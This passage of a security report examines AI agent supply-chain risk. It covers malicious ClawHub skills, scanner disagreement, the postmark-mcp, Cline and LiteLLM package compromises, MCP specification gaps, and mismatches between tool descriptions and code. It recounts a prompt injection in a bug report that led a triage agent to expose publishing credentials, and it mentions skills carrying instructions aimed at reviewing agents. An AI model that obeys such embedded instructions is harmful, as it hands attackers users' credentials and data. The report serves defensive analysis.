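The highest rate, from Liu and colleagues, covers careless as well as malicious code. Their scanner looked for 14 patterns, from obfuscated code to packages with no fixed version. Almost half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of the collection, had only low-severity patterns. Another 8.1% of the collection reached medium severity, for example by sending data to an outside address, and 5.2% reached high severity.

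Correcting the 26.1% for the scanner's precision (86.7%) and recall (82.5%), as shown earlier, gives about 27.4%. This assumes the scanner was as accurate on all 31,132 skills as on the 200 that two researchers labelled by hand. That is doubtful for precision, which falls when problems are rarer, because more clean skills can be wrongly flagged. Problems were somewhat more common among the 200 skills (31.5%) than in the full collection.

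Liu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using specificity, the share of clean skills that the scanner correctly passes, which was 94.2%. Specificity doesn't depend on how common the problems are. Their formula gives:

(0.261 + 0.942 − 1) ÷ (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) ≈ 26.5%

The estimate still assumes that the 200 skills resemble the rest. Allowing for chance and variation in the AI model's answers gives an estimated true rate between 23% and 30%. Both corrections give about 27%, because the scanner's false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out.

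A much smaller share of skills is deliberately malicious. Liu and colleagues reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in 23, or 0.07% of the collection. If the same proportion held for all 1,619 skills in the high tier, about 430 would be malicious, or 1.4% of the collection. That estimate is probably too high, because the 87 were the worst cases. But Liu and colleagues also had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and some of those may have been removed as malware.

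### How ClawHub began screening skills

ClawHub's first new safeguard was a button for reporting skills. According to Antiy CERT, the site automatically hid any skill that at least three users had reported, and each user could have up to 20 active reports. Antiy CERT considered this necessary but far from sufficient without automated analysis and a dedicated response team. Users also usually report a skill after someone has installed it.

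Automated scanning followed within days. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that OpenClaw announced an arrangement in February with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each new skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the skill, ClawHub uploads the whole package, and a language model summarizes what its code and instructions do.

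ClawHub approved a skill automatically if its scan result was benign, added a warning if it was suspicious, and blocked the download if it was malicious. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw told users that the scan was "not a silver bullet" and that a clean result didn't prove a skill safe.

ClawHub later added its own review system, ClawScan, which combines the results of several scanners with information about the skill and its publisher. In the May data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the final verdicts. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and content are consistent with one another. For example, a request for an email password fits the purpose of an email skill but not that of a calculator.

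Users now see two ratings. The audit status is "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", and the risk level shows how much power the skill would have in normal use. A skill that publishes posts could have the status "Review" and a medium risk level without anything being wrong with it. Having two ratings helps users see whether a warning concerns suspicious content or only powerful functions.

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* sets out the rules for publishers. ClawHub can hide a publisher's skills while it investigates a serious finding, and it can ban the account. It also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. An account that reaches a threshold receives an automatic warning, and ClawHub may ban it if a scan after the warning's deadline gives the same result. Publishers can appeal, and ClawHub lifts a restriction if it confirms a false alarm.

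The site's reporting system is for malicious or misleading listings. Someone who finds an ordinary programming flaw in a skill has to tell its author, because ClawHub doesn't maintain other people's code. The screening therefore doesn't make up for the lack of an update system for copied skills, which was described earlier.

### How often the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues, most of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation or the chip company NVIDIA, compared three scanners on the same 67,453 skills. VirusTotal mainly checks the files for known malware. A static-analysis tool checks for risky code and text. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, uses a language model to assess the skill's instructions and the access it requests.

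| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.75% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.57% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.71% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

The scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three. A survey that used only SkillSpector would have reported almost half of ClawHub as risky, compared with about 8% for one that used only VirusTotal. The choice of scanner can therefore change a published rate as much as the choice of marketplace can.

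The scanners' results differ partly because the scanners have different purposes. SkillSpector often flags skills for how much access they have. It flagged 32.7% of the skills that ClawScan rated clean, including one that openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files. It flagged few of the 206 malicious skills, where the evidence was usually in the bundled code or in ClawHub's information about the publisher. For 50 of the 206, no scanner raised an alarm, and ClawScan based its verdict on other information.

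ClawScan sometimes labels skills by honest authors as suspicious. One example is a skill for controlling Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill did what it claimed, but it also accepted commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose and that lacked clear access control. The remedy is to disclose those channels and restrict who can use them.

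The comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody had published human judgements for these skills. SkillSpector and ClawScan both rely on language models, so they may make the same mistakes. More than a third of the registry is labelled suspicious, so users may learn to ignore the warnings.

ClawHub has since changed its scanners. A mid-2026 version of ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* described VirusTotal's results as supporting information that didn't replace ClawScan's analysis. The current audit page lists SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and ClawScan's own risk analysis, but not VirusTotal. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, and not just stopped listing it, it has lost the scanner that flagged most of the malicious skills in May. A.I.G can't inspect one type of compiled file, so ClawHub rejects any skill containing such files until Tencent fixes the problem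 (CVE-2026-84809).

### Five malicious skills that stayed available

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main screening tools, and found five malicious skills that the site had not blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and installed malware that steals data from Macs.
- One claimed to connect the agent to services such as Reddit and Spotify and delivered the same malware as the original ClawHavoc skills.
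- One offered financial advice but always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission.
- One had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new token. The operator could buy the token at the lowest price before the agents received any, then sell at a profit to outside buyers.

Unit 42 reported all five. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts that had published them.

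The last two contained no conventional malware. They used the agent's advice or its owner's money for the publisher's benefit, so an audit limited to malware would have found three malicious skills instead of five.

Unit 42 found five malicious skills, but others may have remained, so the count doesn't show what share of malicious skills ClawHub missed. ClawHub was also slow to respond. The security company JFrog had publicly described the skill for Reddit and Spotify in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub could have removed it after reading JFrog's report, without a scanner detecting anything new.

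Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells products, including Koi's, that protect against such skills. But OpenClaw's decision to remove all five skills supports Unit 42's judgement of them.

A check at publication cannot vouch for content that changes later.

### The counts from mid-2026

The largest count of skills comes from the antivirus company ESET (2026). It analysed about 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May and classified 25,000 (2.8%) as suspicious and more than 3,000 (0.3%) as malicious. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that, over this period, the suspicious total rose from about 10,000 and the malicious total from about 600.

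The number of skills was also growing quickly, so a fivefold rise in malicious skills doesn't mean that skills became five times as dangerous. Copies may also account for part of the total, since half of the SKILL.md files in the GitHub survey described earlier exactly duplicated another file. ESET's malicious group includes skills that use hacking tools such as Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows. Security testers use the same tools, so whether such a skill is malicious can depend on its purpose.

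ESET's 0.3% matches the malicious share in ClawHub's May data, though this may be a coincidence because the two used different collections and definitions. Both figures suggest that malware makes up a much smaller share of a large collection than it did of ClawHub during the ClawHavoc uploads.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports 1.7 million installs of one family of malicious skills. They were on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel, and imitated the skills of an AI tool called Paperclip. The registry first showed installs on 5 July 2026, when the skills were still harmless copies of the originals. They became malicious on 11 July and stole SSH keys, cloud passwords and other credentials. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, by 2 August.

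The same operator also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Researchers detected one in less than two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed available for about three weeks after they became malicious, and were on ClawHub's list of trending skills for part of that time.

An install or download figure measures how often a registry recorded a skill being fetched. It can exceed the number of users, because one person can install the same skill more than once and automated systems can add to the count. Publishers can also inflate it, as the ClawHavoc operators did. An install also doesn't show that the agent ran the malicious part. Some of the 1.7 million installs date from before 11 July, when the malicious part did not yet exist.

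Adding up the installs of related skills inflates the total further. On 11 July, the leading skill in the family had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. By August, several of the skills had nearly 300,000 installs each. The counts were probably similar because people installed all six skills at once, adding six to the total each time. If so, the 1.7 million installs represent about 300,000 installations of the whole family, and a smaller, unknown number of users.

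A registry's count can also miss people who copied the skills from another repository. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that removing a skill from the registry leaves installed copies in place, so users must delete them by hand. Zenity Labs advises users to treat the whole machine as compromised if their agent ran the malicious code, and to replace every credential it could reach unless they can rule out that the code ran.

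## Trusted packages that shipped malicious releases: postmark-mcp, Cline and LiteLLM

As with the skills that turned malicious on skills.sh, whoever can publish a new version of an ordinary software package decides what its existing users receive. Many tool servers, runtimes and libraries come from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, or from PyPI. Unless the user specifies a version, the installer normally fetches the newest one, along with the newest acceptable versions of its dependencies (the other packages it needs). In three incidents between September 2025 and March 2026, the newest version did something its users hadn't agreed to.

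### postmark-mcp: an unofficial copy of an email server

Postmark is a service for sending email from software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, keeps a tool server on GitHub that lets an agent send mail through Postmark. On 15 September 2025, an npm user called "phanpak" published a copy of this server as "postmark-mcp", according to The Hacker News (2025). Version 1.0.16, released two days later, added an outside address as a hidden recipient of every email the agent sent.

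Koi, which published the first technical report, found the change when its monitoring system flagged the new version. The publisher didn't answer Koi's questions, deleted the package and has given no account of the change. Postmark said it had no involvement and had not published its own server on npm before the incident.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reports that all versions of the package appeared between 15 and 17 September and that it was gone by 25 September. The clean versions were therefore current for about two days and the malicious ones for up to eight, so many victims probably never had a clean version. These dates don't fit Koi's description of a tool that worked flawlessly for 15 versions and became part of developers' daily routines, or its warning that a package can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. Koi also wonders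 why an apparently respectable developer turned on the users, while Postmark describes an impostor who built trust to abuse it. The short interval fits Postmark's explanation better, though it doesn't prove what the publisher intended at the start.

The postmark-mcp package had 1,643 downloads in total, including those of the clean versions. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that 20% were in active use, by about 300 organizations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, but Koi had no data on usage or email volume. Nobody has published a count of the emails actually copied.

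Removing the package from npm didn't stop the copies already installed, and no repaired version exists. Users had to uninstall the package, search their email logs for the hidden recipient, and replace any password or key that had appeared in an email. Snyk also advises replacing the Postmark token the server used.

OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records another such impersonation from June 2026, a malicious npm package with almost the same name as the official MCP server for PostgreSQL. When installed, the package sent out the computer's name.

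### Cline: a publishing token that stayed active

Cline is a popular open-source coding agent, available as extensions for code editors and as a command-line program from npm. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, reports that the only change was that installing the program also installed OpenClaw. The editor extensions were unaffected. The maintainers published a clean version, 2.4.0, and stopped supporting 2.3.0 about eight hours after its release.

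The security company StepSecurity noticed the release within 14 minutes. Its technical report, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, which is close to normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. The attackers didn't have to persuade anyone to install Cline, because enough people were already doing so.

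Likhith and Plate disagree about the damage. Likhith calls OpenClaw a persistent foothold for an attacker, since its gateway runs in the background with access to the user's files and keys. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, points out that the release installed OpenClaw without starting the gateway, and compares the attack to a prank. Likhith also cites CVE-2026-25253, the one-click flaw described earlier, but the release fetched the latest OpenClaw, which already had the fix. The maintainers rated the incident low severity, and the evidence supports them and Plate. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Microsoft, which saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. However, the attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that steals passwords.

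Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the theft to an AI agent the maintainers had set up in December 2025 to sort bug reports. The agent read text from strangers and had more access than its job required, so a prompt injection in a report could eventually expose the project's publishing credentials. Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but the maintainers didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. They then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials. However, they deleted the wrong npm token, and the page they used to check their work didn't list the exposed one, which someone used eight days later.

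Users had to update to 2.4.0 and, if they didn't want OpenClaw, remove it separately. Plate saw no need to replace passwords or keys.

### LiteLLM: malware from a compromised build system

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to models from many companies. People use it as a Python library or run it as a proxy that passes requests to the models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. Datadog Security Labs stresses that they were uploaded to the real project, not to a package with a similar name.

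The first technical report was FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). One of the company's engineers had received LiteLLM indirectly, as a dependency of an MCP plugin in Cursor. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which led the engineer to investigate. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

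Both versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and .env files, and sent them to the attackers. The malware also tried to leave a backdoor and to spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the proxy. In 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even during installation.

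Accounts of the exposure differ:

| Source | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

The figures in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) work out to about 780 downloads a minute and FutureSearch's to about 1,020, so the different time spans explain most of the gap in the totals. PyPI's timing is more reliable because PyPI quarantined the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) cautiously warns that anyone who installed or upgraded between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected.

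Like the install counts on skills.sh, these figures don't give the number of victims. Someone who installed version 1.82.7 but never loaded the proxy didn't run the malware. FutureSearch treats 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 through pip, the standard Python installer, as that many infected environments, but several of these may have been temporary copies on one company's machines.

LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), write in *Security Townhall Updates* that their build system automatically fetched the latest version of Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. The scanner ran in the same environment as the release process, where it could read the long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. The attackers then uploaded their versions directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so users who read that code would not have found the malicious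 changes.

The maintainers removed both versions, replaced their credentials and paused releases until 30 March, when they published a clean version, 1.83.0. Affected users had to remove the package, check for the backdoor and replace every credential on the machine. Delay was risky because, as Akamai (2026) reports, a ransomware group announced a partnership with the attackers, who also compromised telnyx, a Python package for telephone services, on 27 March. PyPI explains that one such attack can lead to another, because malware on a developer's machine may find the keys to publish another package.

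### Who could publish a release

The publisher of postmark-mcp owned both the account and the package, so the malicious release required no stolen credentials. Stronger logins or a better-protected build system would not have prevented it. Only npm or the users could have stopped it from being installed.

Attackers obtained long-lived publishing tokens from both Cline and LiteLLM. Cline's maintainers had 39 days between the first report and the public disclosure to fix their release process, and then failed to cancel the exposed token. LiteLLM's maintainers gave a third-party program publishing access it didn't need.

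The standard remedy is trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release only from a named build process and issues a short-lived credential. FutureSearch says this would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, but the attack might still have succeeded because the compromised scanner was already running inside the build system. Dholakia and Jaff therefore also moved the security scans and the release process into separate environments.

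The Cline attack also shows that a project that adopts trusted publishing but keeps its old tokens active remains open to a stolen token. Likhith found that Cline's earlier releases had used trusted publishing, and Plate infers from the package's metadata that the maintainers had never disabled the old tokens.

### Which precautions would have worked

Users can't repair a project's release process, but they can choose which versions to install and when. The usual advice would have had very different results in the three cases:

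| Precaution | postmark-mcp | Cline | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin an exact version | Only if the user had chosen 1.0.15 or earlier | Yes | Yes, if the pin also covered indirect dependencies |
| Wait before updating | Only with a wait of more than a week | Yes, one day was enough | Yes, one day was enough |
| Check the publisher | Yes, on Postmark's own site | No, although the release lacked its usual proof of origin | No |
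| Limit what the tool can reach | No | Partly | Partly |

LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the proxy, protected its users by pinning dependencies to fixed versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations during the attack had no pin and fetched the newest version.

Pinning a package may not pin its dependencies. FutureSearch found that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. Of those, 1,388 specified only a minimum version. A hobbyist who pinned a tool server could therefore still have received a malicious LiteLLM release with it.

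A lock file closes this gap by recording the exact version and a fingerprint of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies. But it protects only the project that uses it. Even if a tool server's developer keeps a lock file, people who install the server from PyPI still get whatever versions its published requirements allow.

Pinning was less useful against postmark-mcp. Someone who first installed the package on 20 September and pinned the newest version would have pinned the malicious one.

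A "dependency cooldown", as PyPI calls it, means refusing to install any version younger than a set age. PyPI uses three days as its example, and StepSecurity's commercial check defaults to two. Either delay would have blocked the malicious versions of Cline and LiteLLM, which lasted only hours, but not postmark-mcp 1.0.16, which nobody publicly exposed until about eight days after its release.

A cooldown relies partly on other people installing the new version first. If everyone waited three days, the crash that exposed the LiteLLM malware might have happened three days later. But a delay also gives automated checks time to work, and StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the Cline release without a user report. A cooldown is also easy to apply. PyPI recommends setting it once for the whole machine, so that it covers every later installation, including indirect dependencies.

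Users could have avoided the postmark-mcp thefts by checking Postmark's documentation, which didn't list the package. Looking up the publisher would have reassured them, because according to Koi, the publisher appeared under a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. For Cline and LiteLLM, checking the projects' documentation would have confirmed that the packages were genuine, so it wouldn't have exposed the malicious releases.

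A more technical check would have caught the malicious Cline release. Cline's normal releases carried an attestation, a signed record of where and how the package was built, but version 2.3.0 had none. Plate advises users to look for these records but concedes that nobody can do so by hand for hundreds of indirect dependencies. Installers would have to automatically reject a version that lacks an attestation when earlier versions had one.

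Limiting a tool's access reduces the damage from a malicious release but doesn't prevent one. If LiteLLM had run in a container that held only the keys it needed, the malware could not have collected the SSH keys and wallets elsewhere on the machine. It could still have taken the model keys, unless the container also blocked connections to unknown addresses. Likewise, if Cline had been installed in a container, its unwanted copy of OpenClaw would have stayed there.

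This precaution fails for postmark-mcp because the server abused the one permission it was supposed to have, which was to send email. The hidden copies went out through Postmark's own service, so a firewall on the user's machine would have detected only normal traffic to Postmark. Approving each email wouldn't have helped either, since the server added the extra recipient after the model made its request.

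### When the next update is a security fix

On 24 March, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. This was sound advice against the malware, but 1.82.6 had a serious flaw that was not yet public. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* describes the flaw, CVE-2026-42208, as an SQL injection in the part of the proxy that checks API keys. It affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and version 1.83.7 fixed it on 19 April.

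At first the pin added no risk, since the clean 1.83.0 had the same flaw, but it became risky once the fix came out. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) reports that the first attack came 36 hours after the advisory reached the global database, and that the attackers went straight to the tables holding the most valuable secrets. Someone who had pinned 1.82.6 in March and forgotten about it could therefore have lost the kind of credentials the pin was meant to protect. People who used the library without running the proxy didn't face this risk.

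A cooldown can also delay a fix, but it ends by itself. A three-day cooldown starts when the maintainers release the new version, and in this case attacks began a day and a half after the advisory. If the release and the advisory had appeared together, users with that cooldown would have been exposed to attacks for about a day and a half. If the maintainers had published the advisory three days after the fix, the cooldown would have added no exposure.

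PyPI therefore recommends pairing a cooldown with a scanner that checks for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates to a project's dependencies, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. A hobbyist who installs packages by hand has to notice the advisory, then either override the cooldown or change the pinned version.

Cline's users have had a similar reason not to stay on an old version. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* describes a flaw in a component of the command-line program that let any website the developer visited read the agent's messages and give it instructions. The component didn't check which website a connection came from, and the same missing check allows DNS rebinding attacks on local tool servers. The flaw could let an attacker run code on the machine, which is more than the hijacked release of 17 February did.

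## Whether the labs' safety rules reach hobbyists

An AI lab can influence volunteers' code by writing rules into the protocol, warning users in its documentation, setting conditions for listing in its directory, choosing its own agent's defaults, and paying experts to repair other people's projects. Protocol rules and warnings reach the most people, but each author or user decides whether to follow them. The other measures have more force but affect less of the software.

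### What the MCP specification requires

The current specification, from July 2026, sets firm requirements for some details but only recommends several of the main protections.

| Subject | Required | Only recommended | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Nothing | OAuth rules for HTTP servers with a login | About 70% of live servers have no OAuth |
| Approval of tool calls | Nothing, formally | A person who can refuse any call | OpenClaw's agent doesn't ask by default |
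| One-click installation of local servers | The full command, a warning and the user's approval | A sandbox with few privileges | VS Code and Cursor had such dialogs before the rule |
| Checks inside the server | Input checks, access control, limits on calls and cleaned outputs | | Three large surveys each confirmed about 100 flaws |

Servers without a login comply with the specification, since "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations," according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Stdio servers should not use the OAuth rules and should instead read their credentials from the computer's environment. The November 2025 version had the same wording, so the latest revision didn't tighten the rule. According to IntuitionLabs, the protocol had no OAuth framework before March 2025, so developers of the earliest servers had no standard login to copy.

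An author who chooses OAuth must meet strict requirements, such as making the server reject any access token that the login service didn't issue for that particular server. Still, every OAuth server that Zhou and colleagues tested had a flaw, usually in the automatic registration of new client programs. The July 2026 text discourages that kind of registration in favor of having each client publish a description of itself at a web address. Servers may keep the old method for compatibility, so the change mainly helps new ones.

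A runtime can conform to the Model Context Protocol specification without ever asking its user anything. The protocol's overview contains the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the same page gives "must" its formal meaning only in capital letters, and here it is in lower case. The page on tools does use capitals, but for a recommendation: "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop".

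The rule on one-click installation requires only the makers of runtimes to act, by adding an approval screen. Delimarsky (2025) proposed it in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* because a link or configuration could make a runtime execute a command that the user had never seen. Anyone can see whether a runtime has the screen.

The rule doesn't cover servers installed before the change or configuration entries that users paste in by hand, which is how many people install tool servers. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command despite the warning, and that an attacker can make such a command look legitimate. A sandbox would help in both cases. The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends sandboxing but doesn't require it.

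### Tool descriptions that don't match the code

Few users will read a tool's code, so they rely on its name and description when they approve a call. The model also uses the name and description to choose tools. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a tool's description doesn't match its code. One tool in their collection was described as providing local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates.

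The researchers, at Fudan University in China, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these, 17,030 had a description. For each one, their program gathered the tool's main function and the functions it relied on, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare that code with the description.

The program asks the model twice, once whether the description and code agree and once whether they disagree, because the model's answer depends on how the question is phrased. A third prompt resolves any conflict between the two answers. In a test on 400 hand-labelled tools, the first question alone found 47% of the real mismatches. The second found all of them, but 21% of the mismatches it reported were false. With all three steps, precision was 96% and recall was 97.5%.

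The program found mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools (the figure Shi and colleagues emphasize) or 11.2% of those it could compare. It found at least one mismatch in 775 servers (35%).

The true rate is probably a little higher, because the 97.5% recall doesn't apply to the whole collection. The 400 tools in the test consisted of 200 that the program had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools had no mismatch, and five of the passed tools did. In the whole collection, however, the program passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so the missed cases count for more:

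- Correctly flagged: 1,907 × 0.96 ≈ 1,831
- Wrongly passed: 15,123 × 0.025 ≈ 378

The total of about 2,209 is 13% of the tools compared, and recall falls to about 83%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five missed cases.

Only some mismatches undermine consent. In the most common type (35.4%), the description overstated what the tool could do. That may waste a call or lead the model to choose a worse tool, but the user hasn't approved anything dangerous. Undisclosed side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information to an outside service, are more serious. They made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 473 tools (2.8% of those compared). Some of the other types can also mislead a user, for example when a tool performs an extra task that its description omits.

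Many of these mismatches are probably accidents. A developer may change the code and forget to update the description, or start collecting usage statistics without thinking to disclose it. Servers with three or more mismatched tools made up 8% of the collection but contained 60% of the mismatches, often of the same type, which suggests that developers repeat their own habits and reuse their own templates.

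Ordinary security scanners miss most of these mismatches. Of the 197 real ones in the test, Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21, although both are designed for MCP.

Another 2,170 tools had no description. Shi and colleagues suggest that some developers don't know how the official Python kit works. If the developer doesn't supply a description, the kit uses the comment at the top of the function, and if there is no comment, it publishes the tool without a description. A user asked to approve such a tool can judge it only by its name and inputs.

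### Whether a beginner can follow the advice on skills

Anthropic's main safeguard for skills is a warning. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* quotes Anthropic's advice to use skills "only from trusted sources", since a malicious skill can make Claude do things that don't match the skill's stated purpose. The warning isn't binding, and users have to decide which sources to trust and inspect skills from the rest.

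A beginner has little to base that decision on. According to ramimac.me, anyone can describe a skill as "verified" or "official", and two skills can have the same name. Popularity doesn't help much either, because the ClawHavoc operators inflated their download counts and the imitation Paperclip skills reached a list of trending skills. The safest way to follow the advice is to install only skills that a company links to from its own website, but this excludes most skills that volunteers write.

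Inspecting a skill is harder. A guide by Agentic Software Engineering advises checking every file, including scripts and images, for unexpected network connections, file access and actions that don't fit the skill's purpose. Anyone can read SKILL.md, but judging a script requires some programming knowledge. The guide also warns about skills that fetch material from the web, because that material can change after the inspection. Inspection is difficult even for specialist tools, as the disagreement between ClawHub's three scanners showed.

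Beginners can still check, without reading code, whether a skill involves a separate download from an unfamiliar site. Refusing all such skills would have avoided most of the known malicious ones on ClawHub. It would also rule out some legitimate skills, and attackers could switch to another method.

A beginner can also ask an agent to review the skill, although Koi's researcher still checked every result himself. The skill's text can contain instructions aimed at the reviewing agent, so a beginner should run the review in an agent with no access to files or accounts and shouldn't treat a favourable answer as proof that the skill is safe.

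### What the official directories check

A directory can refuse to list a tool that breaks its rules, which is a stronger measure than a warning. The official MCP registry makes little use of this power. Publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under, through a GitHub account or a web domain, but the Model Context Protocol project leaves scanning server code to others. An impostor could still list a copy of Postmark's server, but not under Postmark's domain.

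Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive". Its maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. They tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry is a community project with few moderators, so it relies on package registries such as npm and PyPI, and on other directories, for more thorough checks.

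Anthropic's Connectors Directory, which lists tool servers for Claude, has far stricter rules:

| Question | Official MCP registry | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit a server? | Anyone who proves control of a GitHub account or domain | Anyone with a paid Claude plan |
| Does anyone check it first? | The registry checks the name, not the code | Automated checks for all, and a closer review for the "verified" label |
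| Must the description match the code? | Only under the rule against spam | Yes |
| What happens if it has a security flaw? | The listing stays | Anthropic may remove it |

Anthropic requires descriptions to "precisely match actual functionality", which addresses the problem Shi and colleagues measured. It also forbids hidden instructions, unnecessary collection of conversation data and software that fetches new instructions for Claude from elsewhere. Remote servers that need a login must use OAuth. Anthropic reviews software before and after listing it, and can test and remove it at any time.

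According to Anthropic's *Connector verification*, the company has reviewed connectors labeled "verified" for quality and security, while those labeled "community" have passed only automated checks. Anthropic cautions, however, that "Verification isn't a security audit." Claude can suggest any listed connector during a conversation, including a community one, and a beginner may take the suggestion as an endorsement.

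Once a user connects a community connector, Anthropic gives its tools the same capabilities and access as any other connector's. A mistake in the review therefore matters more than it did with ChatGPT Plugins, which could perform only the operations they had declared.

The stricter rules also make the directory less suitable for hobbyists. Listing is free, and Anthropic promises in its *Partnership FAQ* that the review process is the same for everyone. But a developer has to provide support contacts, a test account with sample data and at least three working examples, plus a privacy policy if the software collects data or connects to a remote service. This is routine for a company but a lot of work for someone who wrote a small server over a weekend. Local servers and skills, which volunteers often write, qualify only as part of a plugin, according to Anthropic. A hobbyist can avoid these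 requirements by publishing on GitHub, so the rules probably affect companies more than volunteers.

Anthropic also runs a directory of plugins for Claude Code, its coding agent, which opened on GitHub in May 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026), every submission goes through automated screening, and plugins that pass a stricter human review receive a badge. Anthropic still warns that community plugins may install malicious software and advises users to read the source code first, which beginners can't do for skills either.

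TrendAI's comparison, described earlier, gave no evidence that such badges identify safer software, but it relied on unconfirmed alarms. A better test would compare the rate of misleading descriptions inside and outside Anthropic's directory, because the directory specifically prohibits them.

### Plugin4Shell: agents that didn't check what they installed

Labs have the most direct control over their own agents. These agents can install plugins from a marketplace, and a plugin may bundle skills and tool servers. The marketplace can pin a plugin to the reviewed version so that it doesn't change after review, and the agent should then install exactly that version.

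*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, showed that four major coding agents requested a pinned version but never checked that they had received it.

- **Class:** a missing integrity check.
- **Cause:** the agent trusted the marketplace's pin without comparing it with the files that arrived.
- **Effect:** someone who controlled a plugin's repository could replace the reviewed code and run their own on the user's machine, with the user's privileges. The pin still appeared to be in force, and a user who already had the plugin didn't need to click anything.
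- **Fix:** an update to the agent, where one exists.

| Agent | Maker | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI | 0.146.0 |
| Copilot | GitHub | None found by late September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Google | None planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

The versions come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the makers' pages. For agents without a fix, the remaining protection is knowing who owns each plugin's repository and limiting who can add new sources.

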